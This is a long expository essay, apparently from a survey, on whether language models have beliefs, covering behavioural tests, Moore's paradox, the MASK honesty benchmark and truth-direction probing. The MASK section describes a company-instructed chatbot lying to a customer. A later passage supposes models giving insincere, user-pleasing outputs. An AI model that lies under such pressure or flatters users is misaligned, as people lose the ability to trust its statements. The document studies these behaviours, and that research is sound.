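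Testing whether a model accepts a claim across different wordings and languages can mislead in both directions. Kripke's Pierre, who didn't realise that Londres is London, would fail the test, but he still had beliefs about the city. A pass can also be weak evidence of belief. People have written that Canberra is Australia's capital in every common wording and in many languages, and a program that had learned each of these sentences separately would accept them all.

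### Reversed order, translation and rewording

"A is B" and "B is A" usually state the same fact, but in 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models often could not reverse facts from their training. They invented facts to be sure that a model had seen each one in only one order. After further training on sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", the models could not say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and they gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. When asked about real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

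Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. It suggests that the models had stored something closer to a sentence than to a proposition, since a proposition has no word order. The failure is unsurprising, because training on the Hawthorne sentence makes the title more probable after the name, but doesn't necessarily make the name more probable after the title. The models could reverse a sentence in the prompt, however, so word order limited what they retained from training more than how they could use text in the prompt. These figures are for models from 2023, and models from 2026 may fail less often.

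In the same year Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza asked models for the same facts in several languages. Larger models got more facts right in most languages, but their answers were no more consistent across languages. If a model completes an English sentence about Australia's capital with "Canberra" and the French equivalent with "Sydney", we can't say which city it believes is the capital. Carnap's early proposal that believing is responding affirmatively to a sentence of a particular language would fit such a model better than it fits people.

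Models have since become much better at questions that differ in form but need the same reasoning. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from a test of tracking what other people believe. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers every variant correctly. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, scored 12.3, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and people scored 87.5. People did about equally well on every variant, whereas models still got some right and others wrong. Models still seem to depend on wording, although some variants ask for a list and others for a choice between two answers, and a list gives more chances for error.

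### Belief as what explains behaviour

Accepting sentences is only part of believing. If a tourist insists that Canberra is the capital but books a flight to Sydney to visit Parliament, we begin to doubt that she believes what she said. Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, hold that belief consists entirely in this connection with behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) adopts a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system believes and wants certain things exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires.

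On this view we can't attribute beliefs one at a time, or without desires. A woman who takes her umbrella shows that she believes it is raining only if she wants to stay dry. If she wanted to get wet, the same behaviour would suggest that she thought it was dry outside. This is a difficulty with people, whose desires we have to guess. It is less of a difficulty with a chatbot, because the user can tell it which outcomes count as good and then see what it chooses. (The definition also assumes that the system is rational, and how charitable we should be about that is a problem of its own for text-trained systems.)

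### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used this idea to test whether a model's answers are consistent with its choices. They gave nine models situations that each raise a yes-or-no question the evidence leaves open. In one set of cases, the model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the question is whether a particular player is one. The remaining cases describe social-science experiments that compare two groups, and the question is whether one group's average result is higher than the other's. There are 500 cases of each kind.

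Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs for each case: a numerical probability, two answers on five-point scales, and 13 decisions. One scale runs from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the other is divided into five ranges of probability. When the case is a patient, they simply ask in one prompt whether to recommend screening. In four others, they tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent. In another four they offer a bet on the patient having the disease, and in the last four they state how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

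Smolin and Wilder chose the numbers so that the last three kinds of prompt should get the same answer. A bet that wins 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if not breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of illness, where the average gain (0.1 × 9) equals the average loss (0.9 × 1), so it is worth accepting only above 10 per cent. Screening is also worthwhile only above 10 per cent if missing a sick patient is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy one. A model that believes a patient has a 20 per cent chance of disease, and has the preferences the prompt specifies, should therefore answer yes to all three.

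The hypothesis is that one hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It stands for the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient is ill. For a decision j with two options, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model answers yes, and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ are fixed for each decision, while z varies by patient. Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief that the patient is ill makes a yes more probable. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ.

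Suppose, using invented values, that α = 6.6 and β = 3 for the instruction to screen at 10 per cent. The model then switches from no to yes at logit(z) = −2.2, which is z ≈ 0.10, as the instruction requires. For a patient with z = 0.20, logit(z) is ln(0.25) ≈ −1.386, so the right-hand side is 6.6 − 4.158 ≈ 2.44 and the probability of a yes is 1/(1 + e^(−2.44)) ≈ 0.92. For a patient with z = 0.05, the same steps give about 0.10. A weaker model with α = 1.1 and β = 0.5 would switch at the same point, but the two probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.41, so we could predict little about its answers from its degree of belief.

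A single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for reading it were complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder kept the rule simple and tested its predictions. They estimated each decision's α and β from some of the cases. For new cases, they calculated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then calculated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

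For highly capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The fit improved with general ability and was much poorer for weak models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible rule, made no detectable difference.

The matched prompts test whether a model's decisions stay the same when the question is reworded. Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule to two of the three kinds of prompt, in two of the three subject areas, and used it to predict decisions on the remaining kind in the remaining area. The predictions stayed very accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for weaker ones. This is because GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points lay close to the instructed thresholds however the prompt put the question,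 while those of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B lay further away. Weaker models also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice when it was worded differently.

In the strong models, an estimate about the patient stays the same when the sentences around it change, as we should expect if the unit of belief is a proposition. In the weak models, the estimate still moves the answers in the right direction, but the wording also affects where they switch. That alone doesn't show that weak models lack beliefs, because people are also sensitive to how a choice is presented, and someone who refuses a favourable bet may just dislike gambling.

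It may not take 16 answers to find out what a model believes. For the best models, the answer to the one prompt that asks for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the others together. A strong model's stated belief is therefore a good guide to its other answers, at least about patients, players and experiments, while a weak model's is considerably less reliable.

### How reasoning moves the belief

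Models now usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning varies between runs of the same prompt. Smolin and Wilder examined whether this variation changes what a model believes. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases. The researchers sampled five answers to the probability question from each piece, for a total of 750 answers per model in each area.

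Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning varied less than answers that followed different pieces, and the choice of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation within a case. One run on a Werewolf transcript might dwell on a player's evasive remarks and put the probability that she is a werewolf near 0.7, while another might notice that she voted against a known werewolf and put it near 0.4. Decisions and probability reports also predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. They usually predicted each other to some extent even when they followed different reasoning, so the trained model contributes something that all its runs share.

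A person's opinion also changes as she thinks, and we don't conclude that she had none. But she is one person throughout, whereas the two runs can exist at the same time with different estimates. It may therefore be better to attribute some beliefs to a particular run than to the model's weights. This affects the choice between the candidates for what "I" refers to.

A printed medical risk table would also do well on a test like this. A doctor looks up the patient's age and blood pressure, reads off a percentage and compares it with any threshold she likes. That percentage predicts every recommendation, yet nobody thinks the table believes anything. An interpretationist can answer that people use their beliefs for much more than this. Someone who believes that a patient has kidney disease will also be surprised by a normal blood test and will advise against certain drugs. Smolin and Wilder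 do not test such connections, since every case is a single decision about a yes-or-no question. They grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. But their results rule out the common complaint that a strong model's answers are too disorderly to predict by attributing beliefs to it.

### "But I don't believe that it is"

People normally take someone who states something to believe it. In 1942 G. E. Moore drew attention to what happens when a speaker breaks this connection openly, as in this sentence:

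"Canberra is the capital of Australia, but I don't believe that it is."

"Canberra is the capital of Australia, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true together, because Canberra is the capital whatever the speaker believes. If someone else says of her, "Canberra is the capital of Australia, but she doesn't believe that it is," it sounds normal. So the problem is not in the proposition, and rules like Tarski's, which give only the conditions under which a sentence is true, do not explain the absurdity. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it, and this speaker goes on to deny that she does. If she is only reading the words from a worksheet, she represents nothing about herself and the absurdity disappears.

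Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models react to Moore's sentences as people do. They finished each of 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", in three ways: with "but I don't believe that", with the harmless "but that's okay", and with the contradiction "but it isn't". They told the models that a speaker called Robin had said the sentence and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the 12 models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

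The researchers then changed the wording but not the meaning, either by replacing "I don't believe that" with phrases such as "I don't think it is" or by putting other words between the two halves. No family of models accepted the new versions more often than the originals, though a few individual models did. This is one of the clearest results in favour of propositions, because a model that had only memorised a bad string should have accepted the sentence more often when the string changed. Acceptance also depended on what Robin was doing. When a teacher had asked her to read the first half from a worksheet and add a comment, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 53 percentage points in models that reasoned first, and by 40 in models that didn't. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose much less.

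The models might get these answers right by thinking about what Robin would have to believe, or by applying a rule about such sentences. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues described 12 states that Robin might be in. They asked each model how likely she would be to say a sentence u in a state s, which we can write S(u | s). In separate prompts, they asked how likely she was to be in each state, given that she had said the sentence. If a listener reasons about the speaker, the second set of answers should follow from the first:

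L(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S(u | s),

where P(s) is how likely the state was beforehand. In particular, if Robin would never say the sentence in some state, a listener who hears it should rule that state out.

Most of the models did not follow this rule. Suppose engineers have shown Robin that a glass skywalk is safe, but she steps back because she still believes it isn't. Many models answered that she would say "The skywalk is not safe" and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when the researchers asked who might have said the second sentence, the same models included Robin in this same state. Such mismatches became more frequent when the models reasoned first. On the rewording and worksheet tests, more than 89 per cent of the written reasoning from Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox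 as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. Haiku was the only closed model among the 12, and larger ones may behave differently.

These tests all concern Robin's sentences, but a chatbot can also come close to Moore's sentence in its own answers. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, it outputs "Canberra", and if she then asks whether it believes that, it may output "As an AI, I don't have beliefs". If the first answer is an assertion, the two answers together are as absurd as Moore's sentence. Someone who thinks chatbots make only quasi-assertions won't find them absurd, because on that view the chatbot is more like Robin with her worksheet.

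### Telling a belief from a fact

"I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be a true sentence even though it contains a false one. Anyone who understands belief has to keep the two apart. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a set of 13,000 questions to test whether language models can do so. In one task the user states a belief and asks about it:

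"I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?"

A model asked whether a user holds a belief the user has just stated should answer yes, even if the belief is false. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results for 24 models from the journal version of the study, published in November 2025. Models from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6 per cent less likely. When the belief was somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that…", the difference for newer models was only 1.6 per cent. Dolan's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (2025) reports that newer models correctly acknowledged 95 per cent of false beliefs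 in the third person and 62.6 per cent in the first.

A system that could not distinguish believing from being true would fail with "Mary" as well as with "I". It seems more likely that a false statement from the user triggers a habit of correcting the user. Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation on ten newer or smaller open models in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They used 500 true and 500 false statements and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

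This makes sense if the models are checking the fact instead of answering the question. Someone who seriously doubts that Sydney is the capital is right, and a model that confuses the two tasks will tend to agree with her. The models' written reasoning also supports this explanation. When they mainly checked the statement in that reasoning, only 25.1 per cent of their answers about false statements were right, compared with 75.8 per cent when they reasoned in other ways.

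Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction not to check facts. Accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, while an instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2. So the models can usually tell the belief from the fact, but they often answer whether the statement is true instead of whether the person believes it. Some of the remaining errors on such a simple task may still reflect real confusion, and the study doesn't show how the strongest closed models would do. The prompt is also strange. If a friend said she believed something and immediately asked, "Do I believe that?", a person might well suppose she wanted to know whether it was true.

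### A lie and a mistake

If models have beliefs, they can state what they don't believe. A chatbot that outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may be lying or mistaken, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. In 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues published MASK, a test designed to distinguish the two. They give a model a reason to state something false and record what it states. They also ask it about the same matter in neutral prompts and treat that answer as its belief. They measure honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts.

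Suppose a travel company instructs its chatbot to promote Sydney, and a customer asks which city is the capital. There are four possible results.

| Neutral answer | Answer to the customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | honest and correct |
| Canberra | Sydney | a lie |
| Sydney | Sydney | an honest mistake |
| Sydney | Canberra | a lie that happens to be true |

An ordinary accuracy test measures only whether an answer is true, so it would score a lie and an honest mistake the same. Ren and colleagues reported that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

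Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK depends on models having beliefs that we can elicit. Their results give this some support for strong models, whose answers to direct questions predict much else. But MASK also assumes that the belief stays the same under pressure. If a model's estimate can shift with the reasoning it writes, the company's instruction might change the belief instead of hiding it. A person who talks herself into a falsehood because it suits her employer is at fault, but she isn't lying. An actor isn't lying either, so we must also be sure that the chatbot hasn't taken the instruction as a request to play a part. For facts as familiar as Australia's capital, a lie or a performance is more plausible than a change of mind. On a contested question, the neutral answer is a much weaker standard of comparison.

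### Whether behaviour is enough

Murray Shanahan has long warned against taking talk of a model's beliefs literally. In a 2024 article he argued that knowing which words are likely to follow others is not the same as knowing a fact. A model that gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is" may have information only about what people write. On his view, a believer must also be able to check what they say against the world, which a bare language model cannot do. This is a fair description of a model on its own, but less so of one that can search the web or run a program and correct its answer when the result contradicts it.

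In 2023, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a game of twenty questions with a chatbot. A person who says she has thought of an object has settled on one. When a chatbot says this, we can stop the game, ask it to name the object, and then regenerate its reply. It may name a different object each time, always one that fits the answers so far. The chatbot had not settled on an object, so its announcement was false, or at best a move in a game.

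In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) regard this kind of instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change to a question greatly changes a model's behaviour, it is hard to see that behaviour as serving any one goal. They suggest two replies. The first is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs, as the drift in Smolin and Wilder's experiment also suggests. The second is that the beliefs and goals are stable but the outputs are insincere, because the model produces whatever will please the user.

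The second reply is risky unless there is independent evidence of the belief. If we may call any inconvenient output a lie, no behaviour could show that a model has no beliefs. MASK at least specifies in advance which answers count as sincere. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves call for more measurements of how stable models are when the prompt changes. The 16 outputs are one such measurement, and they support attributing beliefs to strong models, although it is easier for a model to be consistent about a patient's risk of kidney disease than about a goal.

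Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, doubts that even consistent answers would be enough for belief. He argues that a chatbot does not use the knowledge it reports. A chatbot asked for the rules of chess will recite them faultlessly, including the obscure ones, but in a game it may make an illegal move after many good ones. A person who knew the rules that well would follow them. Broersen thinks the chatbot has learned from chess books how people describe the rules and from game records how people move, and that nothing connects the two.

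He supports this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on books that describe the rules wrongly but contain only games with legal moves. The model would recite the wrong rules while playing by the right ones, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. He concludes that knowledge and behaviour agree in today's chatbots only because they agreed in the people who wrote the texts, and that more training will make the agreement closer but will not connect the two causally.

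Broersen's argument is a useful warning against inferring too much from agreement between what a model states and what it does, but it proves less than he claims. Even if a model trained on his strange books would have no connection between the two, a model trained on ordinary books might, since predicting a game may be easier for a model that has extracted the rules from the descriptions. There is also some direct evidence that what a model states affects what it does. When Smolin and Wilder let a model write different reasoning about the same case, its later answers changed with the reasoning. Broersen could reply that the model responds to patterns in the text of the reasoning and not to its content, but then it is unclear what behaviour would count as responding to content.

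He thinks a chatbot's knowledge can differ from its behaviour except when the behaviour is stating truths, because its statements are our only reason for attributing knowledge to it. He assumes that the chatbot does not lie, and he uses "knowledge" in the sense in which a book contains it. He thinks belief involves committing oneself to a proposition while being aware that it might be false, and he finds neither the commitment nor the awareness in a language model. On his account, MASK measures only whether two outputs agree.

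Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in the opposite direction. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, they start from what chatbots evidently do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and infer directly that they have beliefs and desires. This has the advantage of starting from observable behaviour instead of a disputed theory of belief, but the word "answer" is ambiguous. It can mean telling someone what one takes to be true, which a sceptic will deny that chatbots do. It can also mean only producing a sentence that the user can treat as an answer, but a recorded announcement does that too, so belief doesn't follow.

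Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a model has beliefs. They find the evidence for belief strongest in programs that write software. Such a program divides a task into steps, runs tests, and changes its plan when a test fails, and the natural explanation is that it wants the code to work and believes that a certain line is at fault. But its goal comes from the user's instructions, and it usually begins each session with no memory of the last one. Its habits may also come from several stages of training with conflicting effects.

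Goldstein and Levinstein also answer an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that whoever has a belief must be able to give it up in the face of strong evidence. A model's weights no longer change after training, so it might seem unable to revise anything. They reply that it can still revise its answers within a conversation. If a user pastes in a reliable report that Australia's Parliament has moved to Sydney, the model can answer later questions accordingly. It will have forgotten the report by the next conversation, and although people forget too, they seldom forget everything at once.

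For an interpretationist, better behavioural tests could eventually settle whether a model believes what it states. But representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes that Canberra is the capital only if it has an internal state that represents Canberra as the capital and helps produce what it says and does. On this view, two systems could give the same 16 answers even if only one of them had the belief.

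## Looking for truth and belief inside the network

For representationalists, whether a model believes what it states depends on its internal states. We can look for these states in people only very crudely. But when a developer has published a model's weights, researchers can record every number the network computes as it processes a sentence, change any of those numbers, and run the sentence again. Most of this research has looked for a state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

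### How to build a probe

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, and the numbers in these vectors are the network's activations. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so researchers usually record the vector at the full stop, when the network has processed the whole sentence.

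A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from these vectors. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, build theirs in the usual way. They collect sentences whose truth-value they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record a vector for each one. They subtract the average of all the vectors, so that only the differences between sentences remain. Then they look for a list of numbers, w, that makes

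p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. Here h is a sentence's vector after the subtraction. To get w·h, we multiply each number in w by the number in the same place in h and add up the products.

For simplicity, suppose each vector has only two numbers and w = (2, 1). If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has h = (1.2, −0.5), then w·h = 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 and p ≈ 0.87. If "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has h = (−0.9, 0.3), then w·h = −1.5 and p ≈ 0.18. The further a vector lies in the direction of w, the higher p is, so researchers call w a truth direction.

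Researchers then test the probe on sentences that were not used to fit it. The usual score, the AUC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher number than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one scores 0.

A high score shows only that the activations contain information that correlates with truth in those sentences. That information could be, for example, which words tend to occur together. People write "Paris" near "France" far more often than near "Japan", so a probe could score well even if the network registered nothing else.

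### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that were very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. They trained the probes on some negated sentences, then tested them on others, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that accuracy on common facts still fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about what guessing would achieve.

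Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find truth without telling the probe which sentences were true. They relied on the fact that a sentence and its negation have opposite truth-values. For each sentence s, the probe gives one number to s and another to its negation, not-s, and the researchers fit it so as to make this total as small as possible:

[p(s) − (1 − p(not-s))]² + [min(p(s), p(not-s))]²

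The part before the plus sign is the consistency term, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving every sentence 0.5. The confidence term, after the plus sign, prevents this because it is small only if at least one of the numbers is close to 0.

Suppose a probe gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" 0.9 and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives both sentences 0.5, the total is 0.25, and if it gives both 0.9, the total is 1.45. But a probe that gives the first sentence 0.2 and its negation 0.9 also has a total of 0.05, so the method can at best separate the truths from the falsehoods, and somebody then has to decide which group is which.

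Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile when they rephrased sentences with negations. In the same year Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can make the total just as small by tracking a feature unrelated to truth. For any yes-or-no feature, such as whether s is about Australia, a probe could give s 1 and not-s 0 when s has the feature, and s 0 and not-s 1 when it doesn't. Both terms would then be zero for every pair. The proof allows a probe to assign its numbers freely. A probe that uses a single direction can find fewer features, but truth may still not be the only one.

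Herrmann and Levinstein mention that a probe could instead track truth in some other possible world. In a world where Parliament moved to Sydney in 1950, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true and its negation is false, so a probe that tracked truth there would satisfy both terms perfectly.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

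Accuracy requires that what we read from the state is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that. Coherence requires that the state represents a sentence and its negation as opposites, is consistent across combinations of sentences, and stays the same when we reword a sentence. Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state works for every subject, such as cities, numbers and plants. Use requires that the model's output depends on the state as behaviour depends on belief. For example, if a model recommends an umbrella for a wet walk, altering the state that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry should make it recommend something else.

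Coherence bears most directly on the choice of truth-bearer. If a state inside the network changes whenever the wording does, it seems to belong to sentences rather than propositions, as with a model's answers.

### Simple facts and invented cities

The evidence for accuracy is good for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false almost perfectly by the early or middle layers for statements about which country a city is in, for their negations, and for two such statements joined by "and". They needed later layers for sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and for the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, which requires counting.

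A statement can also be correctly labelled true or false when the model has no belief about it. We can check on a map that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added statements about things they had invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to be true or false. They tested 16 open models with between about 3 and 14 billion parameters. Ordinary true-or-false probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even when they could abstain, so such a probe can indicate a belief that the model doesn't have.

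Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object to reading only the full stop. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false before "Latvia", but ordinary probes confidently assign truth values to words like "the" and "city", which are not truth-bearers on any theory. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe examines every token and has a third label, "neither". It recognised the invented statements better than the ordinary probes did.

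### Negation in early and middle layers

Poulis and colleagues showed that how well a probe handles negation depends on the layer. At layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted to plain statements about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones. It classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, and made the same mistake with nearly every other negated truth. It was probably responding to whether the city and the country belong together, which "not" does not change. In the middle layers, a probe fitted to plain statements also classified the negated ones correctly.

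One study compared two directions in a model's activations, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation connected with truth and the other for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 they accounted for about 33 per cent each, and by the middle layers the non-reversing direction was dominant. Someone who examines only an early layer may therefore find word association and conclude that the model does not represent truth.

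The result for the middle layers also counts against the suspicion that probes measure only how likely people are to write a sentence. People rarely write "Paris is not in Australia", but the middle layers group that sentence with true sentences.

### Rewording and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether a model's internal states still distinguish true statements from false ones when the sentences look unlike the text the model learned from. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then fitted a new probe to each altered set. If an old probe fails on the altered sentences, it may simply have been a bad probe, but if a new one also fails, the information itself has become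 harder to find.

They measured how unfamiliar a sentence was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens in the sentence. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 1/4, for example, the perplexity is 4. For OLMo, a model whose training text is public, sentences with higher perplexity did tend to contain word sequences that were rarer in that text.

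On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, and Haller and colleagues found the same pattern in four families of models, even for questions that the model answered correctly. The fall was steepest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and gentlest in Gemma 3 4B, so using a larger model did not prevent it. Translation lowered the AUC more than the other changes did, although it did not measurably raise perplexity. Negation did not lower the AUC of the more flexible of their probes, which suggests that the activations already contained the information needed for negated sentences.

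Part of the loss may not reflect a flaw in the models, since people also misread sentences full of typos and the machine translation may have changed some meanings. The results show that the models separate truths from falsehoods best in familiar wording. They don't show that the probes measured familiarity instead of truth, because each probe still had to separate true sentences from false ones that had been changed in the same way.

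A probe can fail much more sharply when it is not refitted. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" fitted to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions in all five kinds of model. The drop was almost the same whether the paraphrase changed a few words, changed the structure, or came from translating the question into another language and back. The direction therefore mostly tracked the sentences rather than what they asked.

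Some parts of meaning carry over between languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes a direction for negation derived from English sentences and tested on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, none of which were used to find it. Moving the activations along this direction added a negation at least 85.6 per cent of the time, and moving them the other way removed one at least 88.0 per cent of the time. The models therefore seem to represent negation in much the same way in English and Hindi. That would help a model to have one belief about Canberra in both languages, but the model must also connect the same city with the same property in each.

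The evidence for coherence is therefore mixed. It is fairly good for negation in the right layers, but poor for changes of wording and language.

### One direction or several

The evidence for uniformity is weaker. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that plain and negated statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fitted probes to statements about cities, medicines or the meanings of words, and tested each probe on the other subjects. The probe with three answers transferred best, while the ordinary probes transferred poorly.

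They also compared the direction for "true" with the direction for "false". The two were not exact opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were the two ends of a single line. This isn't very surprising, because the direction for "true" had to separate true statements from both false and invented ones, which would pull it away from a line between true and false.

The truth direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues prompted a model to judge whether a statement was correct, and probes for simple facts could then transfer better.

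The uniformity condition is partly for our own convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein would then say that it had beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. Better methods could make the condition easier to meet. If researchers could predict which layer handles arithmetic and which handles geography, they could look in the right layer each time, and their method would still work across subjects.

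### Whether the model uses what it represents

To test whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers have to change its activations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped a model after "The city of Riga is in", moved the activation vector along a truth direction, and measured how the probability of "Latvia" changed. They compared this with the change for a random continuation of the same length, because any change to the activations alters many probabilities. Averaged over all models and subjects, the extra effect on the right answer was 0.439 standard deviations for their probe and 0.155 for the simplest older one. Another older probe reached 0.411 but transferred poorly to new subjects, so a direction can affect a model's answers without being a reliable guide to truth.

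A model can also contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models, which had been through only the first stage of training, with their later versions. In every model, probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, whether or not the statements contained "not". Yet several base models did not use this information when they judged negated statements, and later training corrected their answers. Before that training, the internal state that the probe read was accurate, but these models did not use it as a belief.

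Later training does not always improve a model's answers. Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not, and they often ranked the human texts as more like AI than the AI texts. On average, later training made the answers slightly worse. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 said that at most 7 and 14 per cent of their own messages, respectively, were written by AI. An interpretationist and a representationalist can agree here that the models do not behave as if they believed the messages came from an AI, and that whatever information they have about the source does not guide what they say. There is therefore some evidence that models use the information probes find, but it is partial, and a successful probe cannot establish such use without an intervention or a comparison with the model's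 answers.

### Editing a fact

Another way to look for a belief is to change it and see what else changes. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped producing "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. Apart from activations just before the output, those in a middle layer had the most effect, which suggested that the fact depended on that layer. When they edited the layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead, it also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

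That looks like a change of belief, because it affects advice as well as the original sentence. But Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that such edits are fragile. After the edit, the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", a failure much like the reversal curse. The method also seems to deal with words rather than concepts, since it handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately. The edit therefore changed more than one sentence, but much less than a belief about where the tower is.

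### How deep an implanted belief goes

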